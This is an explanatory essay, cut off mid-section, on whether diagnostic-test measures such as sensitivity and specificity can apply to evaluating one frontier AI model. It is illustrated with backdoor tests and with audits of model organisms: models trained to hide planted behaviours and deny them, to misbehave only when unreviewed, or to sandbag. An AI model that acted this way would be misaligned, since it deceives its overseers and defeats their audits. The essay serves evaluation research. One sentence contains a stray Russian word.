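# Treating an AI model as a single test subject or as one of a population

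## What do sensitivity, specificity and reliability measure?

Sensitivity, specificity and reliability describe how well a test works. Medical and psychological researchers devised them for tests that many people take, and each is a proportion or a ratio of variances over a group. Some researchers have proposed judging evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) models as medicine judges diagnostic tests. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) sketches a clinical science of AI models with "benchmarks reconceived as diagnostic tests", where a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers and researchers score models. *Calibrating alignment evals*, a forum post, argues that a 97% pass rate means something different if the evaluation has a sensitivity of 60% than if it has a sensitivity of 99%. But a developer usually evaluates a frontier model, one of the few most capable AI models at a given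 time, as a single case with few or no comparable models, and it is not obvious what numbers about groups can mean for it.

### Checking a test against a reference standard

To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need an independent way of knowing who has the condition, called the reference standard. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (Chen, Lu and Simonetti, 2023) describes it as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. For the cervical smear test, *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) used colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, followed by a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. All 1,781 women in the data had both the smear and the colposcopy.

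A reference standard can be wrong about who has a disease, so it is not the same as the disease itself. Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017) point out in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* that doctors sometimes replace a gold standard with a better one. That would make no sense if having the disease meant testing positive on the old one.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test, and the reference standard finds the condition in 100 of them. The test flags 90 of those 100 patients and 45 of the 900 without the condition.

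| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the patient | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Test clears the patient | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures of accuracy come out of these four counts:

- Prevalence is the share of the group that has the condition: 100/1,000 = 0.10.
- Sensitivity is the share of those with the condition whom the test flags: 90/100 = 0.90.
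- Specificity is the share of those without the condition whom the test clears: 855/900 = 0.95.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 90/135 = 0.67.
- Negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not have it: 855/865 = 0.99.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated within the columns of the table, and predictive values within its rows. A patient who has just tested positive wants to know whether she is ill, so she needs the positive predictive value, the proportion of people with positive results who are ill. She can't get this from a sensitivity of 0.90, which means that 90% of people who are ill test positive.

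The rows also depend on how common the condition is. Take the same test to 10,000 people of whom only 1% have the condition. It flags 90 of the 100 who have it, as before, but it now flags 495 of the 9,900 who do not. The positive predictive value drops to 90/585, or about 0.15. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

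The likelihood ratio gives the same answer with less arithmetic. It is the probability of a result when the condition is present divided by its probability when the condition is absent. For a positive result, it equals sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.90/0.05 = 18. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. At 10% prevalence, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:1, a probability of 0.67. At 1% prevalence, they rise from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of 0.15.

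CancerSEEK is a blood test that looks for eight proteins and for mutations in 16 genes. According to *Non-Invasive Biomarkers for Early Detection of Breast Cancer*, a study of about 10,000 women with no history of cancer found that the test had a specificity of 98.9%. It flagged 134 women, of whom 26 had cancer. About four in five of the positive results were false, despite the high specificity, because only about 1% of the women in the study had cancer.

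### Spectrum effects

The calculation at 1% prevalence depends on the test having the same sensitivity and specificity in new patients. Early writers on probability in medicine thought it would, because they believed these two numbers depend only on the disease and the test. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of sick or healthy people. They were describing what is now called the spectrum effect, in which sensitivity and specificity vary with how severe the cases are and how healthy the people without the condition are.

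A test's sensitivity can depend heavily on how severe the disease is in the patients tested. *Opportunities for Early Cancer Detection*, a review of blood tests for cancer, gives figures by stage for a test from the company GRAIL. The test detected 16.8% of 849 cancers at stage 1, 40.4% of 703 at stage 2, 77.0% of 566 at stage 3 and 90.1% of 618 at stage 4. *Early detection of multiple cancers* attributes the weak result at stage 1 to the small amount of DNA that early tumours shed into the blood. The test's overall sensitivity is about 52% in the study's mix of patients, but it is about 27% for stages 1 and 2 alone and about 84% for stages 3 and 4 alone. Since the test is the same in each case, the 52% figure reflects the mix of patients as well as the test.

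The same review gives a specificity of 99.52%, from 1,254 healthy controls. *Can Circulating Tumor DNA Support a Successful Screening Test* calls that figure impressive if it holds in screening, but notes that the data came from a case-control study, in which researchers recruit people with the disease and people without it separately, as a screening programme cannot. CancerSEEK had a median sensitivity of 70% in a case-control study and 27.1% (26 of 96 cancers) among the 10,000 women. Some of that gap may come from differences in which cancers the two studies counted, so severity may not explain all of it.

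Specificity depends on what else is wrong with the people who do not have the target disease, according to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of stomach infections. *Blood-Based Multi-Cancer Detection Using a Novel Variant Calling Assay (DEEPGENTM)* reports that another cancer blood test wrongly flagged 21 of 415 controls, a specificity of 95%. Four of the 21 were in hospital with an acute inflammation and two had a benign tumour. If the researchers had recruited only people without such conditions, those six would have been excluded, and the same cut-off would have given a specificity of about 96%. The difference would be larger in a hospital ward, where such conditions are common.

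In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) use a simulation to explain why a test's accuracy varies between groups. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Everyone has some level of blood glucose, for example, and doctors diagnose diabetes above a threshold. A test measures the level with some error, which often puts the reading on the wrong side of the threshold if the person's true level is close to it, but rarely if it is far away. Accuracy therefore depends on how many people in the group are near the threshold. In one simulated population, where 20% had the disease and the distribution of levels had a single peak, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95%. In another, also with 20% prevalence but with levels spread more widely around two peaks, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%.

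Likelihood ratios also vary with the patients tested, although they look like a property of the test alone. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 3.8 in patients with high systolic blood pressure (141 to 240 mm Hg) and 17.0 in patients with lower pressure (100 to 140 mm Hg). If patients in both groups start with a 10% chance of disease, a positive result raises it to about 30% in the high-pressure group and about 65% in the lower-pressure group.

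It is less clear how often the problem is serious. The DEEPGEN test's sensitivity rose only from 51% at stage 1 to 67% at stage 4, a difference that chance could easily produce. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. Where there was a link, specificity fell by between 0.1% and 0.5% for each additional percentage point of prevalence. So a figure from one group may be reasonably accurate for another, but researchers need to check it in the new group.

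For this reason, Barton and colleagues define the sensitivity of a test for a disease in a group as the proportion of people in that group with the disease who would test positive if they took the test. Without a specified group, sensitivity has no definite value. They add that a study's published figure is an estimate, which may be wrong because the reference standard misjudges who is ill or because the sample does not resemble the group. For example, one study of the exercise test for coronary artery disease put its sensitivity at 64% in men and 30% in women, and the figure for women came from a sample of 37.

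Their plainest example is rheumatoid arthritis. If 80% of people with the disease carry a certain antibody, the rheumatoid factor, and a test detects it perfectly, the test's sensitivity for the disease is 80%. But no individual patient has an 80% chance of testing positive, because patients with the antibody always test positive and those without it never do. In juvenile arthritis, the antibody is more common when the disease begins at a later age, so the sensitivity is higher among older patients. Each patient belongs to many groups, such as those defined by age, sex or hospital, and philosophers call the choice among them the reference-class problem.

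### True scores, error and reliability

Sensitivity and specificity suit yes-or-no conditions. Many tests, and most benchmarks, produce a score instead, and a basic question about a score is whether the same subject would get it again. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, gives an example in which a colleague reruns a benchmark on the same ten language models. The colleague uses a slightly different prompt template, another random seed and different people to mark the answers, and the top two models swap places.

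Classical test theory, the oldest statistical treatment of the problem, splits every score in two:

observed score = true score + error

The observed score is the one on the results sheet. The true score is the average the subject would get over endless repetitions of the test under the same rules. The error is whatever pushed the observed score above or below that average. For an AI model, it includes the wording of the prompt, randomness in the model's output, disagreement between markers, and which questions happened to go into the benchmark.

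"True" is a misleading word here, because a true score need not be correct. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. It is reliable because its readings agree with one another, but every true score includes the two-degree error. An automatic judge that always favours the answer presented first would have the same kind of fault, and no reliability study would detect it.

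If errors have nothing to do with true scores, the variance of the observed scores across a group of subjects is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. The reliability coefficient is the true-score part as a share of the whole:

reliability coefficient = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

The reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between subjects. For example, if a group's test scores have a standard deviation of 10, their variance is 100. If real differences account for 84 of that and error for 16, the coefficient is 0.84. The coefficient ranges from 0, when the differences in scores are all noise, to 1, when none of them are. Stanford AIMS Lab applies the same idea to AI by treating each model's ability as a draw from a population of models. Real differences are then the variance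 in ability across that population, so the coefficient can change when the population changes, even if the error stays the same.

The standard error of measurement expresses the error in points. It is the typical size of the error in one subject's score:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of observed scores × √(1 − reliability coefficient)

In the example, this is 10 × √0.16, or 4 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two scores in three will fall within 4 points of the subject's true score. The formula uses group data to give one typical value for everyone in the group, although some subjects may have noisier scores than others.

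Researchers can also measure the error directly by testing one subject many times and taking the standard deviation of the results. Makers of medical devices routinely do this in what Chen and colleagues call a precision study. They measure the same patient repeatedly, with the same operator and device or with different ones. They need no reference standard, because they aren't trying to determine whether the patient is ill. The repeated tests capture only errors that can vary between them. Running a model a hundred times on the same questions, for example, measures the randomness in its answers but not the chance variation from the choice of questions.

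### The group behind each number

| Quantity | Group that supplies it |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | Everyone in the population of interest |
| Sensitivity | Everyone in it who has the condition |
| Specificity | Everyone in it who does not have the condition |
| Positive predictive value | Everyone whom the test flags |
| Negative predictive value | Everyone whom the test clears |
| Likelihood ratio | Those with the condition and those without it, side by side |
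| Reliability coefficient | All the subjects whose scores make up the variance |
| Standard error of measurement | The same subjects, if it comes from the formula; repeated scores of one subject, if it comes from a precision study |

Sensitivity, specificity and the reliability coefficient can't be calculated from a single frontier model because they require a group of subjects. One model falls into only one of the four cells of the two-by-two table, and without a reference standard nobody can tell which column it belongs in. The reliability coefficient depends on variance between subjects, which one model doesn't have. Of everything in the table, only the repeated scores in the last row can come from that model alone.

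## Can a test have a sensitivity for a single model?

Suppose a developer tests its newest model for a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains some trigger. The result is negative. How sensitive was the test?

On one view, the question has no answer. If a backdoor test doesn't flag the model and the model has a backdoor, the share of backdoored models flagged is 0 out of 1. If the model has no backdoor, the share is 0 out of 0, which is undefined. The test is right or wrong once, which doesn't give a rate like a medical test's sensitivity of 0.90.

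A confidence interval doesn't help describe a single case. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) discusses a card game from a dispute about tools for predicting violence. A player loses if the dealer turns up a diamond and wins otherwise, so he should win 75% of the time. Hart and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 66% to 82% for his success rate over 100 deals, and one of 12% to 99% for a single deal. Dawid calls the second interval misconceived. The success rate on a single deal can only be 0 or 100%, so a range of percentages isn't a useful description of it.

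Yet the player does know that he has a 75% chance of winning the next deal. He knows this from the make-up of the deck, and he would know it even if he played only once. Doctors apply a test's sensitivity to a patient in much the same way.

### How doctors apply a group's sensitivity to one patient

A doctor also has one patient, who is either ill or not, and one test result. The test's sensitivity comes from results on other people. *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1979) argues that all statistical inference works this way, going from data on a set of cases to one further case. The step is justified by a judgement that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that nothing known beforehand gives a reason to expect a different result from one than from another. Mathematically, the probability of any set of results stays the same if the cases swap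 places.

Lindley and Novick give the example of a table of 100 patients in which 80% of those with a disease test positive (the sensitivity), and 40% of those who test positive have the disease. If a new patient is exchangeable with the 100 in every respect, the doctor can use both figures. But suppose she comes from another city, where the disease may be more or less common. The doctor may still judge that, if she has the disease, she is as likely to test positive as the earlier patients who had it. The doctor can then use the 80% but not the 40%, and has to find the prevalence in her city from another source. Lindley and Novick add a harder case, in which people without the disease tend to have different conditions in the two cities. The doctor then can't use the earlier false-alarm rate either, only the sensitivity.

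A test can have a sensitivity for a single AI model, provided that the model is exchangeable, in how it would respond to the test, with models on which somebody has measured the test. If having only one case ruled out a sensitivity, it would rule it out for every patient too.

Cases can be exchangeable even if they differ. The statistician Kempthorne objected to treating schools as exchangeable because records showed that they differ widely, and *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) replies that he had confused "exchangeable" with "identical". Dawid gives the example of a large number of students about to sit an exam. Some are much abler than others, but an examiner who can't tell which are which has no reason to expect a pass from one rather than another, and can treat their results as exchangeable. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that anyone who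 judges an endless series of such results to be exchangeable must believe that the share of failures will settle at some value and, on learning that value, must use it as each student's probability of failing.

The judgement depends on what the examiner knows. If she learns that one student, Karl, is particularly bright, the overall failure rate doesn't change, but it is no longer the right probability for him. Similarly, a developer knows that its newest frontier model is more capable than the earlier ones and how its training differed. Either fact could be a reason to expect the test to work differently on that model. For example, the model might be better at recognising a test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, illustrates the general point with an intelligence test that works well on people. A dog would score zero on it, partly because dogs can't read, even though dogs have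 some intelligence.

### The reference-class problem

Even if a model resembles other cases, it resembles several groups of them, and the test may perform differently in each. This is the reference-class problem, which arises for patients too. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, traces it to John Venn's *The Logic of Chance* (1866) and its standard wording to Hans Reichenbach in 1949. Devanesan gives the example of a woman from a population in which 3% of people have a heart attack. She may also have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete, and the rate is different in each group. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, points out that valid medical prediction methods give very different risks for the same patient because they use different risk factors.

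Choosing the narrowest group doesn't always settle the question, because often neither of two groups contains the other, as with smokers and athletes. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) sets out the problem formally in this way. And a group defined by everything known about the woman would contain only her, so it would have no useful frequency.

The choice can reverse a conclusion. In another of Lindley and Novick's examples, 50% of treated patients recover and 40% of untreated ones do. But among men, 60% recover with the treatment and 70% without it, and among women, 20% recover with it and 30% without it. The treatment looks good overall only because most of the treated patients are men, who recover more often than women with or without treatment.

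Dawid shows that several classes can each provide a defensible estimate for the same person. To estimate Karl's chance of failing statistics, an examiner could use his failure rate in other subjects, other students' failure rate in statistics, or his failure rate over repeated attempts at the statistics exam. Each rate is a proper probability given the information used, but the three will usually differ.

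An AI model also belongs to several classes, and "sensitivity" means something different in each:

| Reference class | What the sensitivity would be |
|---|---|
| The model's own transcripts | The share of its harmful transcripts that the test flags |
| Its deployed copies | The share of copies that the test flags, if the model has the backdoor |
| Checkpoints or reruns of its training | The share of versions with a backdoor that the test flags |
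| Its developer's models | The share of that developer's backdoored models that the test flags |
| All frontier models | The share of all backdoored frontier models that the test flags |

### One model's transcripts

Many developers' safety systems include a monitor, a program that reads transcripts (records of individual conversations or tasks) and flags harmful ones. A monitor has an ordinary sensitivity even if it only reads one model's output. To measure it, researchers collect transcripts, decide independently of the monitor which are harmful, and count how many of those the monitor flagged. For example, *Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?* (2026) reports, for each model separately, the share of misaligned outputs that at least one automated check flags and the share of aligned outputs that the checks flag by mistake.

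What a flag means still depends on prevalence, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) shows for a detector of AI-written essays. But researchers can measure prevalence in a sample of transcripts. A monitor also makes enough predictions for researchers to compare them with outcomes group by group. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that this eases the reference-class problem when predictions cover many individuals, although statistics alone can't solve it for one individual.

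A verdict on the whole model is about one individual, and a monitor that classifies transcripts well can still miss a backdoored model. Suppose the backdoor's trigger appears in 1 transcript in 10,000, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful transcripts. If the developer runs it on 1,000 independently chosen transcripts, the chance that it flags at least one harmful transcript is 1 − (1 − 0.00009)^1000, or about 8.6%. The test therefore has a sensitivity of under 0.09 for models like this one, even though the monitor's sensitivity for transcripts is 0.90. If the monitor's specificity is 0.95, it will also flag about 50 harmless transcripts, which someone will have to check before blaming the model.

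Many properties other than backdoors pose a further difficulty. It may be clear whether a transcript contains a lie, but whether a model "is deceptive" depends on how much lying counts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports misalignment as a rate for each behaviour and describes its scoring thresholds as design choices. By its measure, the model Gemma-4-31B had a deception rate of about 70% before the fine-tuning under study (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset). The objection's opening claim, that a model either has a property or lacks it, is true of such properties only once somebody has set a cut-off. A cut-off determines how this model is classified, but it doesn't create more cases.

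### Copies, reruns and other models

A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once, but they all have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Either every copy has a backdoor in its weights or none does. Testing 1,000 copies is therefore like giving Karl 1,000 attempts at the same exam. Suppose the test flags 900 of them. If the model has a backdoor, 0.90 is the test's detection rate for this model, and if it doesn't, 0.90 is the test's false-alarm rate for it. We can't tell which from the 1,000 results, because they would be the same in either case.

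Copies of a model may differ in their scaffold, the software around the model that lets it use tools, plan and retry after errors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, another chapter of the textbook on measuring AI, treats the choice of subject as a design decision. The subject is usually the model alone in tests of knowledge, but in tests of longer tasks it is the model with its scaffold, because the scaffold contributes substantially to the score. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, has results for 134 such combinations.

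Counting each combination of model and scaffold as a subject gives one model many subjects, but this helps to estimate sensitivity only if the property varies between scaffolds. A tendency to delete files without permission might appear in one scaffold and not in another, so each combination would be a separate case with its own right answer. A developer who tested only the bare model would then have tested the wrong subject. A backdoor in the weights is the same in every scaffold, so testing the model in 20 scaffolds gives 20 chances to find the backdoor but still only one case.

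Rerunning training does produce new cases. If a developer trained the same model 50 times with different random starting points, some runs might produce a model with a backdoor and others a model without one. The test's sensitivity would be the share of backdoored models it flagged. These retrained models are probably the closest comparison to the model in question, but training a frontier model even twice is very expensive. Checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, cost much less. However, they come from the same training run, and an early checkpoint may be too weak to behave as the finished model does.

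The classes most like a doctor's earlier patients are the developer's other models and all frontier models. The второй class is larger, but its members have less in common with the model being tested. With either class, researchers need models known to have the backdoor, and the number of those models matters more than the size of the class. The question of whether such similar models count as separate cases applies to populations of models in general.

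### Propensities and degrees of belief

Some philosophers think that a single case can have a probability. Karl Popper proposed in 1959 that a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of a particular set-up to produce a particular outcome. A coin, for example, has some tendency to land heads on its next toss. On this reading, the probability of a flag given a backdoor can be defined without reference to a group of models, as the tendency of this test to flag this model if the model has a backdoor.

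Measuring a propensity usually involves a group. Dawid complains that there is little guidance on how to find a propensity except through frequencies. Devanesan gives a die as an easy case, since 100 tosses of the same die are good evidence about the next toss, whereas 100 patients differ from one another. In this respect, an AI model resembles a die more than a patient does, because a developer can run the same weights on the same test as often as it likes. The developer can therefore measure the model's propensity to be flagged very precisely, but only for the model it has. If that model has no backdoor, its tendency to be flagged "if it had one" is a fact about some other set of weights, and there are many ways to put a backdoor into a model.

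A second difficulty, known as Humphreys's paradox, is that propensities run from causes to effects. Monday's weather may tend to produce rain on Tuesday, but not the reverse. A backdoor can help to cause a flag, so sensitivity makes sense as a propensity. But the developer wants the probability of a backdoor given a flag, which does not make sense as a propensity because the flag does not help to cause the backdoor.

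Bayesians avoid both difficulties by treating a probability as a degree of belief. The sensitivity is then how confident the developer would be that the test would flag this model if the developer learned only that the model has a backdoor. Suppose the test tries a long list of triggers and finds a backdoor exactly when its trigger is on the list. If the developer is 80% confident that any backdoor in this model would have a trigger on the list, the sensitivity is 0.80. For any particular backdoor, the test either always works or never does, as with the antibody test for rheumatoid arthritis, so the 0.80 reflects the developer's uncertainty about which kind of backdoor the model has.

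This makes a single-model sensitivity meaningful, but not necessarily accurate. Devanesan notes that the rules of probability alone would let someone be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow. Jonathan Fuller recommended in 2020 that doctors interpret the probabilities they give patients as degrees of belief. Devanesan replies that this doesn't solve the main problem, because a doctor still has to decide which groups' frequencies should guide the belief. He draws on Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), which argues that every interpretation of probability faces the same choice. People can believe almost anything unless they let evidence constrain their beliefs, and doing so requires choosing a reference class.

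I think the Bayesian reading is still the most useful, because it lets developers do the calculation they need and see which inputs are guesses.

### One negative result

Suppose the developer starts with a 10% probability, called the prior, that its model has a backdoor. The test has a specificity of 0.95 and finds no backdoor. The likelihood ratio for a negative result is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

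If the sensitivity is 0.9, the ratio is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. The odds fall from 1:9 to about 1:85, and the probability of a backdoor falls from 10% to 1.2%. If the sensitivity is 0.5, the ratio is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and the probability falls only to 5.5%. The remaining probability is nearly five times as high in the second case, even though the model and the test result are the same.

The result is almost no evidence about which sensitivity is right. A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 would clear this model with probability 0.865, and one with a sensitivity of 0.5 with probability 0.905. A developer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should still think them almost equally likely afterwards. The developer can average them, which gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a probability of 3.4%, but that figure depends on giving the two equal weight.

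Learning whether the model has a backdoor would help a developer only a little in judging the test's sensitivity. If the model had one and the test had caught it, a developer who began equally confident in the two sensitivities would become 64% confident in the higher one.

The prior is also a judgement about a single case, but it doesn't have to come from counting similar models. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asks forecasters for the probability that a particular model will become misaligned after fine-tuning on a particular set of 1,000 examples. They receive information about the training method, the model's general capability and how often it chose misaligned answers before the fine-tuning. Developers could use similar information to set a prior for a new model, and could check over many forecasts whether such priors tend to be right.

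### How many known positives are enough?

To narrow down the sensitivity, researchers need to try the test on models that they already know to have a backdoor. Suppose they have n of them and the test catches every one. If the true sensitivity is s and the results are independent, the chance of this is s multiplied by itself n times, or s^n. The lowest sensitivity that the results don't rule out at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

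lower bound on sensitivity = 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of the table gives the probability of a backdoor after a negative result if the sensitivity equals this bound, with the same 10% prior and 0.95 specificity.

| Known positives, all caught | Lower bound on sensitivity | Probability of a backdoor after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 2.9% |
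| 29 | 0.90 | 1.1% |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.6% |

A useless test can still succeed once. A test with a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 5% of models whether or not they have a backdoor, so its results don't change the prior probability that a model has one. Showing that the sensitivity is at least 0.9 takes 29 successes in a row on models known to have a backdoor, or 46 such models if the test misses one.

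Running the test 29 times on one backdoored model measures how consistently the test catches that backdoor, so it doesn't count as 29 successes. Successes on 29 near-copies of a model also count as fewer than 29. A developer is unlikely to have 29 frontier models with confirmed backdoors, so most of the known positives would have to be models that researchers had deliberately backdoored. The bound then applies to a new frontier model only if the test would find a backdoor that arose there in some other way as easily as it finds the ones researchers inserted.

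## Can test accuracy be measured on models built to have a known problem?

Researchers can create a model with a known fault by fine-tuning an existing one until it shows some unwanted behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Because the researchers put the fault there, they know in advance what a test should find.

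The proposal is to build many models with a known problem, add clean ones, and give them all to a tester who doesn't know which are which. The known problems serve as the reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of faulty models that the tester flags, and specificity is the share of clean models that the tester passes.

Testing on models built to have a known problem resembles a case-control study in medicine. The researchers choose how many faulty and clean models to include, so their sample doesn't show how common the fault is elsewhere, and a developer still needs another source for the prior probability that a model is faulty. The test's sensitivity may also differ outside the study. CancerSEEK, a blood test for cancer, detected a much smaller share of cancers outside its case-control study.

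In 2020, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme in which teams built detectors for backdoors, which the programme called trojans, and tested them on models prepared for the purpose. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a technique that worked on one type of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another, such as language processing.

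### AuditBench

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 faulty models from one open model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, like constant flattery, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in a particular setting. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

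The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. For half of the models, they fine-tuned Llama on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For the other half, they used 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves this way. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers trained them not to confess. They used a milder method, in which the model imitates replies that don't confess, and a stronger one called KTO, which also penalises replies that do. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models.

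The auditor was an AI agent built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues told the agent that the model it was auditing had a planted behaviour and asked it to identify that behaviour. The agent talked to the model, sometimes with an extra tool, and submitted up to ten guesses. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess correctly described the behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, or 896 audits per tool.

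| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that starts the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

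How the researchers had trained a model affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the KTO training. Success also varied with the behaviour. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The overall 35.5% therefore depends on which faults the researchers chose.

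### Hits without false alarms

All 56 AuditBench models have an implanted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues compared them with the original Llama to check that the training had worked, but they report no audits of clean models. AuditBench therefore gives no estimate of specificity, the share of clean models that an audit correctly clears. Specificity could not be measured under its rules, because "this model has no hidden behaviour" is never a correct answer.

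The success rates aren't quite sensitivities either. The agent has to name the fault, which is harder than flagging the model, but it is told that there is a fault and gets ten guesses. An agent that listed ten plausible faults for every model would do fairly well under these rules, but it would also flag every clean model, so its flags wouldn't help the developer tell faulty models from clean ones.

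It is hard to get a good measure of specificity by adding clean models. In a trial round of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a human team spent 40 hours on five models, some of which had learned to underperform deliberately on tests. The team cleared all three benign models, but the study describes this as relatively easy because those models had no odd behaviours to distract the team. Even if the task had been harder, clearing three out of three would only show that the specificity is at least 0.37, by the calculation used earlier for sensitivity.

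A clean control also needs the same kind of training as the faulty model. Otherwise a test might succeed by detecting side effects of the training. Sheshadri and colleagues found such a side effect in an early version of their models. Because of a mistake in the KTO data, some models had learned to write the user's next message as well as their own. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

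In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the replies. As a closely matched control for each, they trained a partner model on the same user messages but with good replies throughout. Ten prompting-based methods failed to distinguish the faulty models from their partners. The researchers then briefly fine-tuned each model on open examples of the suspected behaviour, letting only a small fraction of its weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster, and with 5% of the weights free to change, all five faulty models learned it faster than their partners.

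This shows that the method can respond to the fault itself. However, it ranks a faulty model against its own clean partner, which the developer of a frontier model doesn't have. To measure sensitivity and specificity, the researchers would have to fix a cut-off and apply it to new models one at a time. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the method's false-positive or false-negative rates.

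Some of the "clean" models used as controls may not be clean. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop exploitable weaknesses on their own by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. If a detector finds one of these weaknesses in a control, the study counts it as a false alarm, even though the weakness is real. AuditBench has a similar problem. It did not remove Llama's existing quirks, so an agent that reports one gets no credit.

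### When a faulty model lacks its fault

The label "faulty" can be wrong too. Before trying their method on AuditBench, Kane and colleagues checked whether its models behaved as documented. They used smaller versions that Sheshadri and colleagues had made from another open model, Qwen3-14B, by training on conversations and then applying KTO. They preregistered two criteria. A model had to show its documented behaviour in more than 50% of replies to prompts that should bring it out. It also had to show the behaviour more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points.

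Only 7 of the 13 models screened passed. Those that failed included the models meant to flatter users, defer to their mistakes and subtly favour Russia's interests.

Suppose that a share q of the models labelled faulty really have the fault. The test flags a share s of those, which is its true sensitivity, and a share f of the models without the fault. The study will then report:

apparent sensitivity = q × s + (1 − q) × f

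If s is 0.80, f is 0.05 and q is 7/13, the apparent sensitivity is 0.45. Even a perfect test would score only 0.54, because it would correctly clear six models that the study counts as faulty. Errors in the labels can therefore make a good test look poor. A poor test can also look better than it is if it reacts to side effects of the training that are present whether or not the fault took hold.

The 7-of-13 result can't be used to correct AuditBench's published success rates, because those come from the larger Llama versions, which all showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. The 50% cut-off is also demanding. A model that slanted a third of its policy answers towards Russia would fail the check, but most developers would still want a test to flag it.

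Dropping the models that fail is not enough either. Kane and colleagues did this, and their method then separated all seven remaining models from ordinary Qwen3-14B. That result puts the method's sensitivity at 0.65 or more, but only for faults that show in most of the relevant replies. Developers most need to find faults that rarely show, which this test did not cover.

A model's label can also be only partly right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used three models, one trained to serve an automated grader, one to serve the company's leadership and one to serve the user. When asked about its aims, the model trained to serve the user named the grader on 5% of questions and the leadership on 7%. The other two named the wrong party on at most 2%.

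### Implanted and natural faults

Even with perfect labels, there may be a spectrum effect, in which a test finds implanted faults more or less easily than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that the faults in their models are too easy to find, because fine-tuning on a single behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. A fault that arose during ordinary training might be more spread out.

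In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking or a habit of mentioning submarines. They implanted each quirk using seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried to identify the quirks from the models' internal activity. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity.

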